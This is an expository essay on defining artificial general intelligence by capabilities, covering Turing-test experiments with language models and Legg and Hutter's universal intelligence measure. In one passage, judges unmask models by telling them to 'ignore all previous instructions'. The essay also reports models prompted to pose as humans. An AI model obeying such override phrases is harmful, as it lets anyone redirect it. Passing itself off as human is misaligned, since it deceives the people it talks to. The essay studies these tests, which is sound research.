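# Defining artificial general intelligence by its capabilities

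## What a capability definition of general intelligence says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with general competence, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. People disagree about what "general" requires. Many definitions answer this by naming abilities. Under these capability definitions, a system counts as AGI if it can do certain things, regardless of how it was built or whether it is conscious. Some people prefer to define AGI by its economic effects. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, mentions two such definitions: $100 billion in profits and 10 per cent growth in world GDP. Profit is a poor guide to what a system can do, because a badly run company could miss the profit figure even with an excellent system.

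People can agree about what today's systems do and still disagree about whether they are AGI. In September 2026, Musser asked several researchers about this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, said that AGI arrived with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people can ask them almost anything. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet first. Agüera y Arcas was considering the range of tasks a system can handle, while Bach was considering how much data it needs to learn them. Musser adds that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow area, and the earliest large language models were general but barely articulate.

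### Where the term came from

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that historians of the term usually cite is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared an arms race between states whose factories and armies could run without people. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious. He cared about whether they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. The criterion of complexity and speed fits oddly with the rest of the definition because it describes the machinery rather than what the machinery can do.

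The name caught on independently of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

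*Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter of that book already public in August 2002, described general intelligence as the ability, in principle, to learn anything (Voss, 2002). It set three conditions on the learning. Learning must be autonomous, so that the system learns from its senses and its own exploration. It must be goal-directed, and therefore selective, because the world offers far more data than any task needs. It must also be adaptive, so that new learning builds on old and adjusts when goals or surroundings change. On this view, the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire, improve and apply skills, rather than having a large number of them. Voss used the chess computer Deep Blue to show that generality can reduce performance on a specific task. He argued that, other things being equal, it would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it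 to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases.

Voss placed generality on a continuum from hard-wired responses through animals such as dogs to people, and he did not require human-level ability. His own project aimed at roughly animal cognition. He would have considered a machine that could learn as well as a dog a large success, but it would have been of almost no interest to Gubrud, whose definition required a machine capable of work such as running a mine.

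In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) gave a definition of AGI that they called loose. An AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. They contrasted this with "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks such as driving or diagnosis. They rejected the label "human-level intelligence" because people's competence varies so much from task to task that nobody could apply the phrase to a machine of a very different design. Self-understanding is the hardest part of their definition to use, because they gave no measure for it and "reasonable" is vague.

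### Acting like a person and acting well

These definitions reflect an older disagreement about what intelligence is. In *What Is AI?*, the section of their textbook that defines the field, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort the answers by two distinctions. The first is whether the standard is human performance or rationality, which is roughly doing the right thing given what one knows. The second is whether the focus is on thought or behaviour. Each of the four combinations has had its own research programme.

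| | Human standard | Rational standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Reproduce the steps of human reasoning and check them against psychological experiments | Draw correct inferences by logic or probability |
| Behaviour | Give answers that a questioner takes for a person's | Choose the action with the best expected outcome |

Behaviour can be judged by how closely it resembles a person's or by how well it accomplishes a task, and arithmetic shows how these standards can conflict. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person using only their typed answers. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The wrong answer is fairly convincing as a human one, since people add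 slowly and sometimes get a digit wrong. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away in the same manner. A machine that always answered instantly and correctly would be better at addition but easier to identify as a machine.

Whether acting like a human conflicts with acting rationally depends on the goal. For Russell and Norvig, a rational agent acts to achieve the best expected outcome, and its builder supplies the objective. If the objective is to pass for a person, then the wrong sum, 105621, is the rational answer. But no single reply can both meet the human standard and serve the person who wanted the sum.

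Russell and Norvig prefer the rational standard because it is mathematically well defined and applies to any kind of agent. They point out that aeronautical engineers never tried to build machines that could fool pigeons. They also concede that perfect rationality is impossible in complex environments because the computation would take too long. The usable standard is therefore limited rationality, which means acting appropriately in the time available, and a machine can meet it without reaching the mathematical ideal.

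### The criteria

Six abilities come up again and again in capability definitions.

The criterion of rational principles requires a system to form beliefs and choose actions by good rules. One such rule is Bayesian updating, a formula for how much evidence should change a probability. Another is that preferences should be consistent, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure of how well an agent achieves goals across many environments, belongs to this tradition.

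Learning from first principles means gaining knowledge or skill from basic rules, observations or one's own experience, without being shown human solutions. The standard example is a program that starts with the rules of chess and becomes strong by playing against itself.

Acquiring untaught skills sounds similar but concerns how quickly a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for. Skill-acquisition efficiency is the amount of skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure it. If the chess program needed millions of practice games, it would still have learned from first principles, but very inefficiently.

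Indistinguishability means that judges cannot tell a machine from a human better than by chance. Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, its learning procedure or the parameters set by training. Voss already expected a later stage at which a system would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome. An assistant that can do every step of a job but drifts off task halfway through lacks goal-directedness, even though it has the necessary skills.

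### Definitions, tests and pass marks

A definition of general intelligence by capability states what a system must be able to do. A test is a procedure for finding out whether a system can do it, and a pass mark is the score at which the testers agree that it can. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To turn this definition into a test, somebody would have to list the kinds of work, weight them, and choose the people to compare the machine with. The word "most" suggests a pass mark, but it is unclear whether 51 per cent would be enough.

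A capability definition depends as much on which people the system is compared with as on which tasks it must do. A 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, also in METR's briefing, has five levels, from "Emerging", which matches unskilled humans at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms all skilled humans. The framework put the ChatGPT of the time on the lowest level, so by that scale it was already a kind of AGI. METR's own definition requires automating the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, is quoted in Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025) as asking for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". No individual person meets that standard if "humans" means humanity as a whole.

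It also matters whether an ability is necessary for general intelligence, sufficient for it, or neither. A system that lacks a necessary ability is not AGI, while a system that has a sufficient one is AGI whatever else it lacks. Turing treated success in his game as sufficient but not necessary. He called it a very strong objection that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a man's and so lose the game, but he replied that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Losing therefore doesn't show that a machine can't think. Pursuing a goal, on the other hand, can hardly be sufficient, since a thermostat does it in a trivial way, as Voss noted. A failed test counts against a system only if the ability is necessary, and a passed test is enough to call a system AGI only if the ability is sufficient and the test really measures it.

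### How a language model works

Most of the systems now in dispute are built around a language model, a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It calculates the probabilities with a neural network, which is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them.

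A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds the network real text, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of writing. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method matters to the question of learning from first principles because nobody has to supply a correct solution, only a way to recognise one.

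The developers then normally freeze the weights and release the model, so conversations don't change the weights. The model can still learn from the text it is given. If that text includes a few made-up words with their made-up plurals, the model will often form the next plural by the same pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model loses the skill when the examples are removed from the text, so in-context learning on its own doesn't meet Voss's requirement that learning be cumulative.

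In the textbook sense, an agent is anything that acts, although Russell and Norvig expect a computer agent also to perceive its environment, persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. Industry uses the term more loosely, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search or a calculator. The paper treats being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

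A language model only produces text, so a harness has to turn that text into action. The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out the actions it requests, usually in a loop that runs until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

### What counts as the system

A language model asked to multiply two twelve-digit numbers may get the answer wrong if it works from its weights alone. If it runs in a harness, software that connects it to tools such as a calculator, it can use the calculator and report the result. Whether "the system" can multiply therefore depends on whether the harness counts as part of it. Counting only the weights seems harsh, since people are allowed pencil and paper. But a harness can also contain much of its programmers' own thinking about the task, in which case the score partly reflects their abilities.

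Where the system's edge is drawn matters even more for criteria about learning and change. A model with frozen weights acquires no lasting skill by itself. If its harness keeps a file of notes, it can carry a lesson from one day to the next, so the model and harness together learn something. If the system is the whole laboratory that trains the model, it acquires new skills and alters its own weights all the time, and would easily satisfy the self-modification criterion. Turing saw that his question would stay indefinite until he specified what he meant by a machine, and one of his conditions was to exclude "men born in the usual manner". The laboratory fails that condition because its engineers are part of the system.

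Voss made a related point about training data, writing that when people select and format the data before a program receives it, the additional intelligence "resides in the human, not the software". Widening the boundary of the system makes the criteria easier to meet but weakens the case for crediting the machine. No single boundary is correct, but the same one has to apply to all three criteria. Someone who credits the harness with learning a game, the laboratory with self-modification and the bare weights with conversation has described three different systems, none of which has met all three criteria.

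## Passing for human in Turing's imitation game

Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question "can machines think?", which he believed was too meaningless to deserve discussion. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. People can find out whether a machine can do well in a particular game by having it play.

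In its original form the game has three human players. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then has a machine take the man's part, and asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for its appearance. The interrogator can ask about anything that can be put into words, and Turing's sample questions range from a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge to a chess endgame. This breadth makes the game a plausible test of general intelligence. Researchers now usually play a simpler version, in which a person and a machine both claim to be human and the judge decides which one is.

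Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes, to be enough.

Some later writers have turned this forecast into a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of its judges. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman made news on that basis in 2014, as The Daily Dot reported. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mark. Participants saw two Reddit discussions side by side, one real and one written by a language model, and mistook the generated one for the real one 39 per cent of the time. That is over 30 per cent, but they were still right 61 per cent of the time, so they could tell the difference, though not very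 well. Turing's 30 per cent was a guess about how far computers would get by the year 2000, whereas his standard for the test was that the interrogator should go wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with language models. They released the first results as a preprint in March 2025, and the version published in *PNAS* in May 2026 includes a longer replication.

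Several earlier experiments used only two players: a judge talked to one partner and then said whether it was human. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 77 per cent. But in this format, a judge who trusts everybody will call every machine human. That trust no longer helps the machine when the judge talks to two partners and knows that exactly one is a person. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person instead of with an idea of what people are like. Judges picked out older language models more than 90 per cent of the time in this harder format.

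Jones and Bergen's judges saw a split screen with two chat windows, one connected to another participant and the other to an AI system. They could send messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, they said which partner they thought was human, how confident they were, and why. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that judges could not identify it by its speed. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as a judge and four as the human witness. This produced 1,023 usable rounds, and the typical conversation had eight messages.

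The experimenters told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also supplied useful background, such as recent news. In some games they also told the model to write like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. If interrogators could not spot even ELIZA, a score near 50 per cent for the other systems might only mean that the interrogators weren't trying.

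| How often judges picked the system as the human | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The baseline for these figures is 50 per cent. A judge who cannot tell from the two conversations which is the machine can only guess, and will pick the machine as the human half the time.

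Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. This rule is fairly generous because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. LLaMa with the persona passed among the undergraduates at 45 per cent, but with only 108 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 36 to 55 per cent. GPT-4.5 without the persona also passed among the online participants, at 42 per cent in 76 games, but it would have failed at the same rate with more games. The evidence for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much stronger, since its rate was well above 50 per cent in both groups.

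Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers tested GPT-5 instead. When the models used the same persona as before, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. ELIZA's rate fell to 17 per cent. GPT-5's lead over the real people was only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

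It is hard to say how much the extra time helped the judges. GPT-5's 59 per cent is well below the 76 per cent that GPT-4.5 scored with online participants, but both the model and the time limit had changed. LLaMa is the fairer comparison, and its rate among online participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. Even with three times as long, judges could not reliably identify either model as a machine.

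### A machine that seems more human than people

The 73 per cent rate is odd because judges who could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person should have picked it as the human about half the time. The judges did respond to some difference between the two, but usually mistook which one was human. Reversing all their verdicts would have given the right answer in 73 per cent of the games.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that, by the logic of the test, a machine can score no better than 50 per cent, so a higher score means that the experimenters did not run it properly. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, judges might well prefer the one who was more talkative or told better jokes. Judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine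 can fit their idea of a person better than an actual person does. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have matched the machine's score if they, too, had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

This reply seems right about what the judges were doing. It also means the score depends on the judges' expectations, which can change quickly. Someone who has learned that chatbots can write in slang will no longer take slang as a sign that the writer is human. A model tested in 2025 might therefore get a different score from judges a few years later.

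### How the judges decided

Turing imagined an interrogator who asks for poems and sums, but Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk about daily life or personal details in 61 per cent of games. In half, they asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language (27 per cent) or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent), and some said they could "just tell".

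Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a trick like telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges in general. Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were also unusually accurate, because a witness who didn't know something that any AI would know was probably a person.

Judges took ELIZA for the human in 23 per cent of the five-minute games, slightly more often than they did GPT-4o. Jones and Bergen found that many chose ELIZA because it did not match their idea of an AI. One judge said that an AI would not be so rude. Some judges may also have been careless. GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA in this test, although it can at least attempt to answer a question about chess or write a sonnet, and ELIZA's rules are far too simple to do either.

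### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or how closely a witness fits people's idea of a person, and does not measure intelligence directly. The two were easy to confuse in 1950, when a lack of intelligence was the most obvious thing that would give a machine away. Now a model is more likely to give itself away by knowing too much. In UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models succeeded because they made humanlike mistakes. Avoiding the inconsistent choices people make would not help a machine in this game and might hurt its chances.

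This weakens the argument that passing the game shows general intelligence. Turing took success to be sufficient because an interrogator could probe almost any subject. A machine that survives four minutes of small talk has not shown that it could survive such probing, even if the judge was free to try it. The result still demonstrates an ability, though mainly a social one. The machine had to seem more human than the particular person the judge was also talking to, and a simple trick like bad spelling is not usually enough on its own.

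The persona also raises the question of who deserves the credit, since GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent when the researchers told it what sort of person to be. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the pass. Every AI system needs some instructions, ELIZA consists of nothing else, and a model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona into the weights instead of writing it in a prompt.

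But even without the persona, the model knew that it was in a Turing test and what it had to achieve, and it still could not work out how to behave. In UC San Diego's announcement, Bergen distinguishes between being able to appear human and being able to figure out what that would take. The system that passed was therefore the model together with a persona that people had selected by experiment. This is fine if the test is only about imitation, but it is a bigger problem if the test is meant to show general intelligence, because working out what a judge will find convincing is the part that takes some thought.

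### Block's machine with stored answers

Even a perfect imitation might come from a process without intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine whose programmers have written out in advance every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with their exchange so far and sends the next line. It would answer as an intelligent person would, though it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, a doctrine he called psychologism. If he is right, no amount of good conversation is sufficient for intelligence.

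Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to how it uses language rather than to its inner workings. The machine resembles a man reciting love poetry that someone else is whispering to him, in that the words are good but not his own. This may be a better explanation than Block's, but the imitation game remains flawed, because a judge who sees only typed text cannot tell whether the words are the speaker's own.

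A more practical reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose, conservatively, that a judge can choose from only a thousand messages at each turn. If the judge sends eleven messages, about the median in the fifteen-minute games, there are 10^33 possible sequences. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10^11 weights, so it cannot store a table of whole conversations. It must be doing something that carries over to conversations it has never seen. This doesn't answer Block's point of principle, because he only needed the machine to be conceivable, but it does mean that his example poorly describes the systems that passed. They could still be relying heavily on remembered fragments. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the models or give them problems unlike anything in their training data.

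### French's questions about human experience

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but argued that a computer that had not lived in the world as people do could never pass a rigorous version. The judge could ask questions whose answers depend on associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001) gives some examples. On a scale from 1 to 10, how good is the name "Flugly" for a glamorous Hollywood actress, or for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film? How good would banana peels be as musical instruments? Before the game, the judge collects ratings from many people and averages them. The judge then identifies the computer as the witness whose answers are further from the average.

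That paper answered Peter Turney's claim that a program could produce humanlike ratings by counting how often words appeared together on 350 million web pages. The paper found that his program failed even on simple questions because it could not take account of context or how the concepts were related. Language models also learn from text, but they learn much more from it than which words occur together. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among interrogators' least effective strategies, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

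This is evidence against the idea that a machine must have lived a human life to talk like someone who has. It does not test French's method, which uses obscure comparisons that few people have ever written about and checks the answers against ratings collected beforehand. That method could also misidentify the human witness as the computer. Any one person's ratings will differ somewhat from the average, and a model that had learned the average could be closer to it than the witness is.

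French also doubted that anyone could repair the game to make it a test of intelligence in general, because human thought depends so much on human bodies and experience. French recommended studying abilities such as categorising, generalising, making analogies and learning to understand intelligence. A machine could be very good at these and still lack any knowledge of why "Flugly" is a bad name for a film star.

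### Weak and strong versions of the test

Rahimov and colleagues defend the Turing test but think researchers have been running weak versions of it. They object that Jones and Bergen's participants switched between judge and witness, played repeatedly, and received no reward for being right. They also think more judges should have spotted ELIZA.

Their own experiment compared two set-ups using the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B. In the simple version, a judge chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, the judge talked to a person and the model at once for five minutes. The judge and the human witness worked together, and both earned a 50-cent bonus if the judge was right. Both had to pass a short quiz on the rules first. When the model had instructions to act human, 18 of 41 judges identified it in the simple version and 22 of 31 in the enhanced one. Without those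 instructions, the numbers were 28 of 41 and 27 of 29.

So the same model can look convincing in one test and fail a better one. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered, because the time, the format and the rewards all changed together. It also doesn't show that stronger models would fail. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 400 times as many weights, and Jones and Bergen's judges could also compare it directly with a person. Rahimov and colleagues mention another trial, with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time, and they attribute this to the longer conversations. But GPT-4 Turbo is an older model, and the fifteen-minute games suggest that extra time alone does not expose newer models with a persona. The lack of rewards is a more serious criticism, because people who earn nothing for a correct answer may be content with small talk, which the models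 do well.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass a much stricter test by the end of 2029. The stake was $20,000, according to *The Million Dollar Long Bet*. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text for two hours per candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

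Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longer games. It gives a judge time to return to earlier answers, set a real problem, or teach the candidate something and check whether it remembers. The rules do not require expert judges, but a committee with a representative from each side chooses them, and Kapor's representative has good reason to want skilled ones.

The bet is a worse test in one respect, because it uses only three judges. If they could not tell the candidates apart, the computer would come in the top two of four only about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour. A perfect imitator could therefore easily fail a trial. Jones and Bergen's 1,023 games give a much more reliable estimate, but for a much easier test. Forecasters still expect Kurzweil to win. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), users of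 the prediction site Metaculus gave a computer an 85 per cent chance of passing under the bet's rules.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 meet the criterion of indistinguishability in Jones and Bergen's games, and LLaMa-3.1-405B probably does too. The games were text chats of five to fifteen minutes, with unpractised judges and a persona written for the model. Jones and Bergen leave games of an hour or more, expert judges and rewards for correct verdicts to future work. Their results also don't show whether a model could pass by voice.

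## Intelligence as the rational pursuit of goals

The imitation game can only rank machines by how closely they resemble people. Russell and Norvig's rational standard avoids this by comparing what an agent does with the best it could have done. A definition of intelligence based on that standard must also specify which goals count, in what surroundings, and how much time and knowledge the agent may use. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a formula that sets no limit on the agent's computing power. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) makes the shortage of time and knowledge part of the definition.

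*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) groups Wang's definition with Legg and Hutter's as accounts of how an agent deals with its environment, and presents Wang as following Legg and Hutter. But Wang published his definition in 1995. Legg and Hutter quoted it in 2007 among several definitions that mention limited resources, and argued that a definition should not include such limits.

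### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter condensed a collection of experts' informal definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wanted the definition to apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they described an agent only by the signals it receives and sends. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action.

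In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, exactly one lands heads half the time, and neither or both do a quarter of the time each, so the agent should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

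The reward takes the place of instructions, because a tester can't assume that a machine understands language. A dog trainer uses treats for the same reason. Legg and Hutter concede that the agent has to find out what the task is while trying to do it. A low score could therefore mean that it failed to work out the task or failed to do it.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how patient one is. They did not want the definition to contain an arbitrary setting for patience, so they allowed only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, however long the agent runs.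 Each environment then determines how much early and late rewards count. They measure an agent's performance in an environment by its expected total reward, written V.

The "wide range of environments" consists of every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low K because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random digits have a very high K because usually no program much shorter than the string can print them. The weight of an environment is 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves the weight.

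An agent's universal intelligence is its performance in each environment, multiplied by the environment's weight and added up:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, E is the set of all admissible environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the score.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and conclude that using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent. Because their measure gives simple environments most of the weight, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average.

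*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number puzzle is weak evidence for the razor. It shows that intelligence test writers choose simple patterns, not that the problems an agent meets elsewhere will have simple answers.

### What the formula rewards

The formula uses expected reward because a good decision can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each one and gives it to the player if they say yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer. Environments in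 which a reliable pattern suddenly becomes fatal take longer to describe than those in which it continues, so they have less weight in the total.

Legg and Hutter ranked some simple agents to check that their formula gave sensible results. An agent that acts at random comes at the bottom, apart from any that try to do badly. Deep Blue scores very low despite its skill at chess, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. An agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation beats Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. It does better still if the table includes its last two moves, because it can then discover, for example, that a game gives a reward only when the agent alternates between two actions.

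Looking ahead raises the score further. In a game that Legg and Hutter based on a playground slide, an agent that rests at the bottom earns a small reward each round. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that considers only its next reward climbs only by accident.

This order agrees with most people's intuitions about flexibility. But Legg and Hutter set no score at which a machine would count as generally intelligent, and could not say how people would score. They thought a human would do well in very simple environments but were unsure beyond that, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher. The formula therefore does not yet define AGI in Gubrud's sense of a system that can replace people at work.

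The weights make this problem worse. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to write down, chess has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and going from beginner to world champion would not visibly change an agent's score. Neither would learning to run a mine. A high scorer could probably learn such things, since the abilities that help in thousands of small environments should also help in large ones, but the score would hardly depend on whether it could.

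### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that maximises the measure, and he and Legg derived the measure from it. AIXI starts with every program that could be its environment and assigns each a probability based on its weight. After every observation, it discards the programs that predicted something else and lowers the probability of those that gave the observation a low probability. For each available action, it then calculates the future reward it could expect under every remaining program if it keeps choosing as well as possible. It averages these rewards, weighted by the programs' probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average.

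In the coin game, AIXI would at first consider many possible biases, as well as more complex patterns such as coins that alternate. If two heads kept coming up, it would become less confident that the coins were fair and start guessing two. This combines Bayesian updating with consistent preferences, so AIXI meets the criterion of rational principles about as purely as anything could.

Nobody can build it, because K is not computable. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces some output would require knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell which of those programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were known, calculating all the possible futures would be hopeless in practice.

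### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs it. For example, agents A and B are tested in three environments, which have a K of 1, 2 and 3 on the original reference machine. On another machine, the second environment takes one more bit to describe, so its K rises from 2 to 3.

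| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Weight on the original machine | Weight on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Score on the original machine | 0.525 | 0.55 | | |
| Score on the other machine | 0.50 | 0.45 | | |

B is the more intelligent agent on the original machine and A is on the other one, although both agents behave exactly as before.

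Legg and Hutter knew that the order could change. They argued that one machine can run another's programs if it is first given a translator, so K can never change by more than the translator's length. They expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. A fixed number of bits does matter less when K measures the complexity of longer strings. In the intelligence formula, however, every bit halves or doubles a weight, so with a 100-bit translator a weight could change by a factor of up to about 10³⁰.

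Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. They imagined an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward for ever and another leads to no reward. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Every agent that starts with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the unrewarded one scores below 0.001.

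The choice of machine also affects what AIXI does, because it determines AIXI's initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that makes AIXI obey any chosen computable rule, such as "do nothing". They gave a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. While AIXI obeys, its observations fit this environment as well as they fit one without the penalty, so it gets no evidence that the penalty isn't real. It therefore keeps obeying unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

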